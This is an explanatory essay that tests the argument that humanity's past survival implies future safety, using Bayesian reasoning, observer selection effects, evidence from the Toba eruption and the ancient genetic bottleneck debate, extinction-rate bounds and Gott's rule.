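# Humanity's past survival as evidence of future safety: observer selection, relativity and cosmic time

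## The argument from past survival, and the ideas needed to test it

The survival argument is that because humanity has survived past catastrophes, future ones are unlikely to end it. It appears in newspaper columns and popular science, usually in reply to warnings about nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and in a more careful form in academic work on extinction. Testing it requires working out how much a record of survival should lower the estimated probability of future extinction. That work draws on statistics, fossils, the philosophy of evidence that only survivors can collect and, for a few hazards, relativity and cosmology.

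The argument from past survival is a response to high estimates of existential risk. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk this century at about one in six. Cyprus Mail's *Long-termism* (2022) quotes that figure and argues that the human race is hard to kill off, because the climate has gone through all sorts of extremes and life has survived them all.

Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

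1. Humanity has come through many catastrophes in at least 200,000 years, and none of them ended it.
2. If those dangers had been very likely to end the species, it would probably not have lasted this long.
3. So the chance that such a catastrophe ends the species is low, and so is the chance that the species ends in any given year.
4. The dangers ahead resemble the dangers behind, or humanity's ability to cope has grown at least as fast as the dangers have.
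5. So humanity will probably survive the dangers ahead.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are the premises. Step 5 also needs a time period, since even a very small yearly chance adds up to near certainty over enough years.

The science journalist Annalee Newitz defends a version of this argument in Gizmodo's *Why Humans Will Survive the Next World-Ending Catastrophe* and in the book *Scatter, Adapt, and Remember*. Ramez Naam's review of the book, Scientific American's *Can Humans Survive Mass Extinction?*, quotes Newitz's reason for thinking that disaster need not mean doom: "the world has been almost completely destroyed half a dozen times", and life survived each time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a narrower version of the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He writes that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so it is at first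 sight unlikely that any of them will wipe it out in the next hundred. Unlike Newitz, he does not extend this reasoning to dangers of humanity's own making.

### Events, years and resemblance

The statement "We have survived everything so far" combines claims about particular events, a length of time and the future, and each claim needs different evidence.

Discover's *Five Apocalypses Humanity Has Survived* lists the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago, the last ice age, bubonic plague, the diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas, and the eruption of Tambora in 1815. A list like this bears on lethality, the chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, ends the species. But an event belongs on the list only if humans were there to survive it, which excludes most of Newitz's near-destructions of the world. The great mass extinctions came long before humans, and by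 Newitz's own figure each killed more than 75% of species. Life continued, but a species picked at random would probably have died. Newitz also places humans among the survivors because, according to the geologist Mike Benton, the animals that survive tend to be adaptable and numerous, and humans are both. That may well be right, but it is an argument from humanity's traits rather than from its record of survival.

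The claim about time concerns the extinction rate, μ, which is the chance per year that the species ends. Its inverse, 1/μ, is the expected waiting time until extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses only the length of humanity's survival. This requires no list of events, so it covers even hazards that nobody has thought of yet. But survival time alone cannot distinguish rare, deadly catastrophes from common, less deadly ones. A disaster that strikes once in 50,000 years and has a one-in-two chance of ending the species gives a μ of 1 in 100,000, and so does one that strikes once in 1,000 years with a one-in-a-hundred chance. A species that has lasted 200,000 years would have to examine past events to tell which of these it faces.

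How long the record is depends on what did the surviving:

| Span | Length in years | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear age | 81 | First atomic bombs, 1945 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 to 315,000 | Fossils from Ethiopia and Morocco |
| Genus *Homo* | About 2 million | Earliest members of the genus |
| Life on Earth | About 4 billion | Origin of life |
| Universe | About 13.8 billion | Big Bang |

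The age range for *Homo sapiens* comes from two finds that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use: Ethiopian fossils about 195,000 years old, and a Moroccan fossil about 315,000 years old whose skull may be more primitive. Even if the species is only about 195,000 years old, the nuclear age makes up about one part in 2,500 of its history.

That leaves resemblance, the question of whether the future is like the past in the relevant way. No record of survival, however long, can help answer it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restrict their result to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. In practice this means natural risks, the dangers that exist without human activity, and leaves out human-made risks such as nuclear weapons. OnlySky's *Against doomism* makes no such restriction. It lists things humanity has survived, from an ancient population bottleneck through plagues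 to the Cold War, and concludes that humanity will keep muddling through. It grants that today's dangers may be bigger than any before and replies that better technology, more energy and more education have also made humanity much more able to respond. That may be true, but technology is also the source of many of the new dangers, so whether the dangers or the ability to respond has grown faster has to be argued case by case.

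Two objections to the survival argument recur in the literature. The selection objection is that people can only look back on a past that their ancestors survived, so an unbroken record might reflect that filter rather than low danger. The novelty objection is that having survived old dangers may not be evidence that we will survive new ones. Bostrom raises both within a page of stating his own version of the argument. He writes that new technologies bring "threats we have no track record of surviving", and adds in a note that selection effects somewhat weaken the evidence even for natural hazards.

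### The species and its civilisations

To end the species, according to the review article *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments that people inhabit, and leave any remaining humans unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Newitz's Gizmodo article relies on how difficult this is, arguing that if six billion people died in a world of seven billion, a billion would be left. Newitz acknowledges that survival could include people living underground on insects and mould and slowly losing the ability to speak and write.

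Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a forecasting contest that defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of the population within five years, and "extinction" as a population below 5,000. OnlySky reports that the ancient bottleneck cut humanity to as few as 2,000 people, though other researchers dispute that figure. If it were right, the bottleneck would count as an extinction under the contest's definition, even though proponents of the survival argument often cite it as a disaster that humanity survived.

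Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only the war that kills everyone would prevent all future human history. He believed most people see the difference between peace and the 99% war as the greater one. Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which it never recovers.

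Ord's one in six is an estimate of existential risk in this wide sense. The Cyprus Mail column takes "existential" to mean a threat to the existence of the human race, and objects that a few breeding pairs would almost certainly survive a nuclear winter. Even if that is true, much of Ord's estimate could still hold.

*Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, but civilisations have collapsed many times. In Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*, Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, says that such collapses rarely have a single cause; the fall of the Western Roman Empire in 476 followed centuries of political, economic and military trouble. An argument from past survival to the safety of modern civilisation must therefore start from a record that is much shorter than the species' and includes many failures.

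### Bayes's rule

Step 2 of the argument moves from "this danger would probably have killed us" to "so it probably was not that dangerous". Bayes's rule gives the size of that move. It starts from a prior, the probability given to a hypothesis before taking some evidence into account, and yields a posterior, the probability afterwards:

P(hypothesis given evidence) = P(evidence given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

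Suppose a shed contains 100 climbing ropes, 20 of them invisibly frayed inside. A sound rope always holds, while a frayed one has a 50% chance of holding on each climb. A climber takes a rope at random, so the prior probability that it is frayed is 20%. If it holds on the first climb, it is one of the 80 sound ropes or one of the roughly 10 frayed ropes that would also have held, so the posterior probability that it is frayed is 10/90, or about 11%. If the same rope holds for three climbs, the probability falls to about 3% (2.5/82.5), because on average only 2.5 of the frayed ropes would have lasted that long.

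This calculation is often easier with odds. The prior odds of frayed to sound are 1 to 4. The relative likelihood is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival, which here is one half divided by one. Multiplying the prior odds by the relative likelihood gives posterior odds of 1 to 8, which is the same 11%. The relative likelihood measures what the evidence contributes, and two people can agree on it even if they disagree about how many ropes were frayed to begin with. Their posteriors will still differ. Someone who thought that 90 of the ropes were frayed would, after three good climbs, still put the chance that the rope is frayed at just over one half.

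### Evidence that has passed through a filter

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied where to armour bombers. Armour was too heavy to put everywhere, and the obvious evidence was the pattern of bullet holes in planes that came home. Anders Sandberg recounts in *Observer selection effects* that Wald advised putting the armour where the returning planes had no damage.

Some invented numbers show why. Let 200 bombers take one hit each, 100 in the engines and 100 in the fuselage, and let 60 of the engine hits and 5 of the fuselage hits bring the plane down. The mechanics on the airfield then count 40 planes with holes in the engines and 95 with holes in the fuselage. The fuselage looks like the part in trouble, and the engines look fairly safe precisely because hits there are deadly. This mistake, treating the cases that got through a filter as if they were all the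 cases, is survivorship bias. (The story is neater than the work behind it. Wald's memoranda set out general methods for estimating the vulnerability of each part of a plane from the damage on survivors.)

Wald's survival did not depend on whether the bombers returned, and the air force knew how many had taken off. Humanity is more like a crew inspecting the holes in its own plane, which it can do only if the plane returned. An observation selection effect is a filter on evidence that arises because someone has to exist to collect it. For example, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if human evolution needed ten million years free of asteroid impacts, then any humans who look will find ten million impact-free years in their evolutionary past, whatever the true rate of impacts. The anthropic shadow is the literature's term for the catastrophes that, for this reason, could never appear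 in anyone's own past.

The same applies to the rope. If a break would have killed the climber, she could only have done the calculation after a run of climbs in which the rope held. Whether her 3% is still correct is disputed.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Much of that dispute is about what a person may infer from the fact that she exists. Philosophers have two main rules for this, which give different answers in a simple example. Suppose the number of people who will ever live depends on a fair coin toss, with 10 people if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Each person is numbered in order of birth. One of them knows all this but hasn't seen the coin or her number.

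Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if drawn at random from all actual observers in some chosen group, here everyone who ever lives. Both heads and tails produce people, so before she looks at her number she gives each a probability of one half. She then finds that she is number 7. The chance of drawing that number is 1 in 10 if the coin landed heads and 1 in 100 if it landed tails. Her number is therefore ten times as likely under heads, and her probability for heads, the small world, rises to 10/11.

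Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. She therefore starts by giving the large world a probability of 10/11, because it has ten times as many people. Learning that her number is 7 then favours the small world by ten to one, as before, so she ends with a probability of one half for each.

So the rules disagree both before and after she learns her number. SSA's answer also depends on the choice of group. If the group also included a trillion people elsewhere who exist however the coin lands, being number 7 would be almost equally improbable on heads and tails, and SSA would give nearly the same final answer as SIA.

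Popular writers use informal principles similar to these rules. OnlySky appeals to the mediocrity principle, the assumption that one's vantage point is not special, to argue that people alive today are unlikely to be witnessing the end of humanity. SSA is one way to make that principle exact, but in the example it favours the world with fewer people, so being typical does not guarantee a long future.

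### Light cones and cosmic time

For hazards that come from far away, it matters what anyone on Earth could have seen by now. A past light cone is the set of all events from which a signal no faster than light could have reached a given place by a given time. If a star 1,000 light-years away exploded 400 years ago, the explosion is still outside Earth's past light cone, and no telescope can detect it for another 600 years. A danger that travels at almost the speed of light, as the hypothetical process of vacuum decay would, arrives at almost the same time as the first sign of it.

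Observers moving relative to one another disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Cosmologists therefore use cosmic time, the time since the Big Bang as measured by clocks at rest relative to the average expansion of the universe. On this scale, the universe is now 13.8 billion years old, and Earth formed when it was a little over 9 billion years old. Having a common scale makes it meaningful to ask whether Earth formed early or late compared with other planets, including those whose present state we cannot see.

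## What surviving particular catastrophes shows about how deadly they are

Writers who list the disasters humanity has survived usually want to show that such disasters are not very lethal. Whether an entry supports that depends on how badly the event harmed the people alive at the time. Surviving a disaster that barely affected them suggests it was not very dangerous to the species, but the same list may include disasters that nearly killed everyone and so probably were very dangerous.

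### The Toba eruption

Toba, a volcano on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago and threw out roughly a thousand times as much material as Pinatubo did in 1991. It was probably the largest eruption humans have lived through. According to the review *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, the main worldwide danger from an eruption this size is a "volcanic winter", in which sulphur from the volcano forms a haze high in the atmosphere that blocks sunlight and cools the climate for years or even decades. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose linked Toba to a bottleneck, a sharp fall in population that leaves its mark on the genes of later generations. The idea that Toba nearly ended the human species has circulated ever since.

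Evidence from Africa does not fit this idea well. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to sediments from Lake Malawi that show no severe volcanic winter in East Africa, and to archaeological sites in South Africa where people thrived both before and after the eruption. Most great apes show no population bottleneck around that time, with the possible exception of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that a short, severe catastrophe followed by a fast recovery could have escaped notice, since some of the climate records average conditions over decades.

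*Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (Park, Lane and colleagues, 2026) largely closes that gap for eastern Africa. The researchers studied mud from Lake Chala, a crater lake on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, where a pale layer and a dark layer form each year. The pale layer consists mostly of diatoms, microscopic algae that bloom in the cool dry season, when the lake water mixes more deeply and brings nutrients to the surface. The dark layer forms during the rest of the year, which is mostly wet. Toba's ash makes a band 0.3 millimetres thick among these layers, so the researchers could examine the seasons before and after the ash fell one at a time.

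In the first dry season after the ash fell, a thick pale layer formed, though hardly any had formed in the previous 260 years or so. The next dark layer was thin, which suggests the rains were poor. By the third year the lake was again mixing less deeply. Park and his colleagues conclude that the eruption brought drought and modest cooling for less than two years. They put the cooling at no more than 1°C, with a best maximum estimate of about 0.5°C, and think it unlikely that the eruption significantly affected people in Africa.

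The temperature figure assumes that the chemistry of the lake mud changes in proportion to the cooling. Evidence from one African lake also can't show what happened to people in parts of India, where the ash was thick. But a disaster confined to places like that could not have wiped out a species that was living normally in Africa.

The genetic side of the argument has weakened too. Geneticists estimate a population's "effective size", which is roughly the number of breeding individuals that would account for its genetic diversity if they mated at random. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* gives estimates for the period between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago. The effective size of the Khoisan of southern Africa fell to 74% of its earlier peak and that of the Yoruba of West Africa to 31%, while Europeans fell to 9% and Asians to 8%. One worldwide catastrophe is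 a poor explanation for declines as uneven as these. Small groups leaving Africa and founding new populations would explain the European and Asian figures better. More generally, Bansal and Nichols (2025) warn that researchers who take an apparent decline in effective size for a population crash are frequently mistaken. (Genetic methods can err in the other direction as well, since they can miss a crash that lasts only a few generations.)

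So Toba is good evidence that even a very large eruption is not very deadly, mainly because it seems to have done little harm in Africa. It is weak evidence that humanity can recover from near-extinction.

### The proposed bottleneck 900,000 years ago

A better candidate for a near-extinction is much older. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people. They concluded that humanity's ancestors had shrunk to about 1,280 breeding individuals by around 930,000 years ago and stayed at about that number for about 117,000 years. *Homo sapiens* did not yet exist, so the species in danger would have been an ancestral one.

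Their program, FitCoal, works from the site frequency spectrum, a tally of how many genetic variants appear once in the sample, how many appear twice, and so on. Population size affects this tally, and FitCoal looks for the population history that best fits the observed one. But very different histories can produce nearly the same tally.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested whether this had caused an error in FitCoal's result. They constructed a history that had only a mild decline but produced almost the same tally as the severe bottleneck. From that tally, FitCoal inferred a sharp bottleneck that had not occurred, while two other programs recovered the history roughly correctly from genomes simulated under it. Deng's team also points out that Hu's team detected the bottleneck in African populations but not in others. This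 is hard to explain, because non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so both groups had the same ancestors 900,000 years ago. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it.

Members of the original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), blaming mushi, the program Deng and his co-authors used to construct their mild history. FitCoal calculated the expected tally much more accurately than mushi when both were checked against ten billion simulations. When Zhou's team simulated a population that had gone through the bottleneck, FitCoal detected it but mushi did not. The team also found no significant difference between the bottlenecks inferred for African and non-African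 populations, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026).

If mushi is as inaccurate as this, the mild history may not resemble the severe one as closely as Deng and his co-authors thought. But they objected that FitCoal finds bottlenecks where there are none, and detecting a real one does not answer that objection. The figure of 1,280 is still too uncertain to be strong evidence.

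Fossils are little help because, as Ashton and Stringer (2023) explain in *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, the fossil and archaeological records for this period are sparse and the remains are too old to yield DNA. Hu's team regard a gap in the fossil record as support for the bottleneck, but in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, Chris Stringer points to several sites that people occupied at the time, which could mean there was no bottleneck.

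Genetic evidence of a small ancestral population does not necessarily mean that the species was close to extinction. Many methods of estimating past population sizes from DNA treat humanity's ancestors as a single population that mated at random. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, dropped that assumption and found a better fit with two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. The population that contributed about 80% of the ancestry of people alive today went through a sharp bottleneck just after the separation. They suggest this may have been a founder event, in which a small group migrates and starts a new population. The other population had an estimated effective size of about 39,000, so if they are right, the bottleneck did not bring the whole species close to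 extinction.

If Hu's team are right after all, their bottleneck would still be an odd item on a list of catastrophes, since it lasted 117,000 years, or nearly 5,000 generations. It would show that a very small population can survive for a long time, but also that a natural change, perhaps the colder and drier climate that some blame for it, had brought humanity's ancestors close to extinction. That is a reason to rate such changes as deadlier than if the population had come through them unharmed.

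### The Black Death and the Chicxulub asteroid

The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the middle of the fourteenth century, but it could not have ended the species because it never reached the Americas or Australia. Most of that geographic protection is gone. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors note that modern travel could now spread a disease much further when it would once have stayed local. Many people in the affected regions also survived, which is evidence about plague but weaker evidence about other diseases in a world without isolated continents.

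The asteroid that struck Chicxulub in Mexico 66 million years ago wiped out the dinosaurs, apart from birds. Humanity's ancestors at the time were small mammals, and their survival shows that some small mammals could live through such an impact. It shows much less about whether large animals that breed slowly and eat a lot, as humans do, could survive one too. *Homo sapiens* itself has never faced an impact on this scale.

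### How often such events happen

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors collected estimates of how often the main natural hazards occur. Dividing 200,000 years by each interval gives the number of events that *Homo sapiens* should have faced so far:

| Event | Average interval in years | Expected number in 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Supereruption, newer estimate | 17,000 | 12 |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 | 0.4 |
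| Supereruption, older estimate | 1.1 million | 0.2 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million | 0.03 |
| Flood basalt | 32 million | 0.006 |
| Supernova | 100 million | 0.002 |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million | 0.001 |

A supereruption here means a volcanic eruption that ejects more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. A flood basalt is an immense outpouring of lava, a type of event that geologists have linked to mass extinctions. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are stellar explosions whose radiation could damage life on Earth if they happened close enough.

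Humanity has no track record of surviving most of these hazards, because it has probably never faced them. Asteroids about 1 km across are a borderline case, and some researchers think they would not cause a global catastrophe. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen only about once in 15 million years.

Only supereruptions seem to have happened often enough for humans to have survived several, and even that depends on which estimate of their frequency is right. They are about 65 times rarer in the estimate Mason and colleagues published in 2004 than in the one from Rougier and colleagues in 2018.

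### From a count of survivals to an estimate of lethality

The rule of succession gives an estimate of how deadly one kind of event is, based on how many such events humanity has survived. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule in the eighteenth century and applied it to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

Let q be the lethality of one kind of event. Suppose that, before looking at the record, one considers every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely. This is a uniform prior. The calculation then runs as follows:

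1. The chance of surviving one event is 1 − q, so the chance of surviving k independent events is (1 − q)ᵏ.
2. By Bayes's rule, the posterior for q is proportional to (1 − q)ᵏ. The area under that curve between 0 and 1 is 1/(k + 1), so the posterior density is (k + 1)(1 − q)ᵏ.
3. The chance of surviving the next event is the average of 1 − q under this posterior. That average is k + 1 times the area under (1 − q)ᵏ⁺¹, which comes to (k + 1)/(k + 2).
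4. The expected lethality is the remainder, 1 − (k + 1)/(k + 2) = 1/(k + 2).

Before any events are observed, the expected lethality is 1/2. After one survival it is 1/3, and the chance that the true lethality is above one half is still 1 in 4. So someone who knew only that humanity had survived Toba would have no reason to feel safe about the next eruption like it. After 12 survivals, the number of supereruptions that the newer estimate implies, the expected lethality falls to 1/14, or about 7%, and the chance that the true lethality is above one half falls to about 1 in 8,000.

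The number 12 is uncertain because it comes from dividing one number by another, not from counting dated eruptions. If the older estimate is right, Toba may have been the only supereruption in our species' history, and the answer goes back to 1/3. Most geologists regard Toba as a single eruption that lasted about two weeks, but *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* presents evidence from seabed ash layers for six eruptions over about 10,000 years.

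The rule also assumes that the events are alike. Estimates of Toba's size run from 2,800 to 5,300 cubic kilometres, several times the minimum for a supereruption, so surviving a dozen smaller eruptions would show less about how deadly another Toba would be. The problem is worse when the events are of different kinds. The rule would give an expected lethality of 1/7 for Discover's mixed list of five apocalypses, but it is unclear what kind of event that figure would describe.

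The odds of surviving different eruptions may also not be independent, since one eruption could leave the population too small to withstand another soon afterwards. The rule also treats all survivals alike, so an eruption that barely affected anyone in Africa lowers the estimate exactly as much as one that left 1,280 people alive. And it doesn't correct for any distortion in the record that arises because only survivors can observe it.

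The rule's most important assumption is that nobody knows anything else about the event. A uniform prior starts from an expected lethality of one half, which is very high for an eruption, and 12 survivals are too few to overcome it. If supereruptions happened every 17,000 years and each had a 1 in 14 chance of ending a species, the species would last about 240,000 years on average. Yet *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, long enough for about 100 supereruptions at that rate. If each had a 1 in 14 chance of ending *Homo erectus*, its chance of surviving them all was about 1 in 1,700. The true lethality is therefore probably well below 1 in 14, if supereruptions are that common.

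People who know something about how eruptions cool the climate can start from a better prior. Suppose this knowledge justifies an expected lethality of 1 in 1,000, held as firmly as if humanity had already survived 998 supereruptions. Surviving twelve more would lower the estimate only to 1 in 1,012. The record of survival therefore matters most for dangers that nobody understands. For Toba, the evidence that eastern Africa cooled by about half a degree probably lowers the estimate more than humanity's survival does.

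### Collapses of states

When a state collapses, it usually leaves survivors who can describe what happened, so historians can count the states that failed as well as those that lasted. Small or short-lived states are easy to overlook, but archaeologists can correct the count by finding more of them. Humans can't do the same for the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, because it would leave nobody to find the evidence.

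People usually survive the collapse of their states, and complex societies have often recovered, though it can take centuries. When the palace states of Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for roughly 400 years. They regained it by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people of the eastern Mediterranean, so their recovery drew on a skill that had survived in another region. Mass death does not always cause collapse either. The Black Death killed a far larger share of Europeans than any modern war, but kingdoms such as England and France survived it.

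These cases are only a rough guide to a civilisation whose parts all depend on one another. Trade now makes many local disasters easier to survive, because ships can bring grain to a country whose harvest has failed. But a breakdown of trade itself could affect every region at once, and there might be no unaffected neighbour to learn from or buy food from. Past recoveries show that people can rebuild farming, towns and writing after losing much of what they had, but not whether they would rebuild a worldwide industrial economy or how long that would take. No such economy has yet collapsed, so there are no cases to count, and the rule of succession leaves the estimated chance of recovery at its starting value of one half.

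## What 200,000 years of survival shows about the natural extinction rate

The length of humanity's survival limits how high we can plausibly estimate natural extinction risk to be, even where there are no past catastrophes to count. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ask how high the extinction rate from all natural causes combined could be before 200,000 years of survival became very improbable.

### The constant-rate model

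If the chance of extinction, μ, is the same every year, a species has a chance of 1 − μ of surviving one year, (1 − μ)² of surviving two and (1 − μ)ᵗ of surviving t years. When μ is small, this is almost exactly e^(−μt), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, a species has a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years and a 14% chance of lasting 200,000.

Extinction rates vary over time, but fossils of many kinds of organism suggest that a constant rate is a good approximation. At a constant rate, a species doesn't become more likely to die out as it ages. Someone who knew the rate, μ, would therefore learn nothing more about the species' future from its age. Age is informative only because nobody knows μ, and a species is more likely to survive for a long time if μ is low.

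Let L be the probability of surviving t years at rate μ, so that L = e^(−μt). A species with a negligible extinction rate would almost certainly survive, so L is also the relative likelihood of μ compared with a negligible rate. (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use 1 in 100 million a year for the comparison, which makes 200,000 years of survival 99.8% probable.) Rearranging gives the rate that corresponds to any chosen L:

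μ = ln(1/L) / t

For a record of 200,000 years, the paper's two main limits work out like this:

- If L is 0.1, ln(1/L) is 2.30, and dividing by 200,000 gives a rate of about 1 in 87,000 a year, or 0.12% a century.
- If L is one in a million, ln(1/L) is 13.8, and the rate is about 1 in 14,000 a year, or 0.69% a century.

A natural extinction risk of 1% a century is above both limits. A species facing that risk would have about 2 chances in a billion of lasting 200,000 years.

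The limits become stricter in proportion to the length of the record:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly limit, L = 0.1 | Yearly limit, L = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
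| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

There is a case for using the longer records, since natural hazards did not change when *Homo sapiens* first appeared in the fossil record. But the last row needs care, because a line of descent can continue while species that branch off it die out, and the genus *Homo* has lost several. Every living species descends from an unbroken line of ancestors going back about 4 billion years, to the origin of life. Putting that figure into the formula would give a limit of 1 in 1.7 billion a year for any species, although mammal species usually die out within a few million years. The 200,000-year record gives a weaker but safer limit because it measures the survival of our own species.

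### If the rate has varied

The calculation still works if μ has changed over time, but the limit then applies to its average over the whole record, so a long record can't rule out short periods of high danger. If the extinction rate had been 1 in 1,000 a year for 1,000 years, humanity's chance of surviving that period would have been only 37%. Yet the period would add just 1 in 200,000 to the average yearly rate over 200,000 years, well within even the stricter limit of 1 in 87,000.

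Humanity's long survival limits how high the average natural extinction rate could have been, but it can't rule out that the present is a period of above-average risk. The limit applies today only if natural risks are now no higher than their past average, which is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave out human-made risks. If farming, medicine and a larger population have made humans harder to wipe out, today's natural rate is below that average and the limit still holds.

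### From relative likelihoods to probabilities

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues express "modest confidence" in the limit of 1 in 87,000 and "near certainty" in the limit of 1 in 14,000. The first limit has a relative likelihood of 0.1, which means that a rate of 1 in 87,000 makes humanity's survival a tenth as probable as a negligible rate does. This does not mean there is a 90% chance that the true rate is lower, because a probability for the rate itself requires a prior.

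Suppose someone starts out 90% sure that the rate is 1 in 87,000 and gives the other 10% to a negligible rate. The record cuts her odds from 9 to 1 down to 0.9 to 1, so she should still give the higher rate a probability of 47%. The record supports the other limit much more strongly. Someone who started out 99.9% sure that the rate was 1 in 14,000 would end up giving it a probability of about 0.1%.

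A more realistic prior covers the whole range of possible rates. It could be uniform, like the one behind the rule of succession, or log-uniform, which gives equal probability to each tenfold range, here from 1 in 100 million up to 1 in 100. After 200,000 years of survival they lead to these results:

| Prior | Chance that μ is above 1 in 87,000 | Expected μ | Chance of extinction in the next century |
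|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05% |
| Log-uniform | 0.6% | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.009% |

The tempting reading of the first limit is therefore correct under a uniform prior but too pessimistic under a log-uniform one. The uniform prior strongly favours high rates. It gives the range between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000 fifty times as much probability as all rates below 1 in a million combined. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* contains a similar objection to uniform priors in general, that they treat a probability between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes produce a given result only rarely.

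### Gott's rule

The uniform prior leads to a well-known formula that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached by different reasoning. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that the timing of his visit was not special, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If so, the Wall would last for another third to three times its current age, or roughly 2.7 to 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

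Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects*, applied the same reasoning to humanity. Let t be the age of something so far. If the present is equally likely to be any moment in its total lifetime, then the share of that lifetime already past is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. It will last at least Y more years if that share is no more than t/(t + Y), so:

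P(lasting at least Y more years) = t / (t + Y)

For a 95% range, Gott leaves out the first and last 2.5% of the lifetime, which puts the future between 1/39 and 39 times the length of the past. With an age of 200,000 years, humanity would have between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years left. Gott notes that anyone with a better estimate of the species' age could use it instead. An age of 315,000 years gives a range of about 8,100 years to 12.3 million years.

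The constant-rate model gives the same formula to anyone who starts with a uniform prior over μ:

1. By Bayes's rule, the posterior for μ after t years of survival is proportional to e^(−μt). The area under that curve is 1/t, so the posterior density is te^(−μt).
2. For any given μ, the chance of surviving Y more years is e^(−μY).
3. Averaging that chance over the posterior gives t times the area under e^(−μ(t + Y)), which is t/(t + Y).

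Laplace's rule of succession gives almost the same result if each year counts as one trial. The chance of surviving Y more years is then (t + 1)/(t + Y + 1), and for t = 200,000 the extra 1s make almost no difference. But the result depends on how long a trial is. If all 200,000 years count as a single trial, the chance of surviving another 200,000 is 2/3 instead of about 1/2. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a version without this problem, which gives exactly Gott's formula for an event that has never happened.

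### Objections to the rule

The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that Gott's reasoning works only for someone who doesn't know how old the thing is. A person who finds a ticking 30-minute timer and doesn't know when it started can reasonably assume that it is equally likely to be at any point in its run. Once she sees that it has run for 20 minutes, she knows it has 10 left, but Gott's rule would give it a two-in-three chance of lasting at least 10 more minutes and a one-in-three chance of lasting at least 40. The rule also gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living to 150.

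In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. By Gott's rule, each had a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it wouldn't, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. Caves reports in a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), that all six dogs had died before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

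Gott has since published his own test. In *Space Longevity*, he reports that his 95% range proved right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, with one case undecided. The count assumes that none of those still in office would serve past the age of 100. The match is close, but it doesn't answer Caves, who agrees that the rule works for a large group chosen without regard to age. In such a group, predictions that are too long for long-serving leaders can balance predictions that are too short for new ones. Errors can't balance in this way for humanity, which is a single case with a known age.

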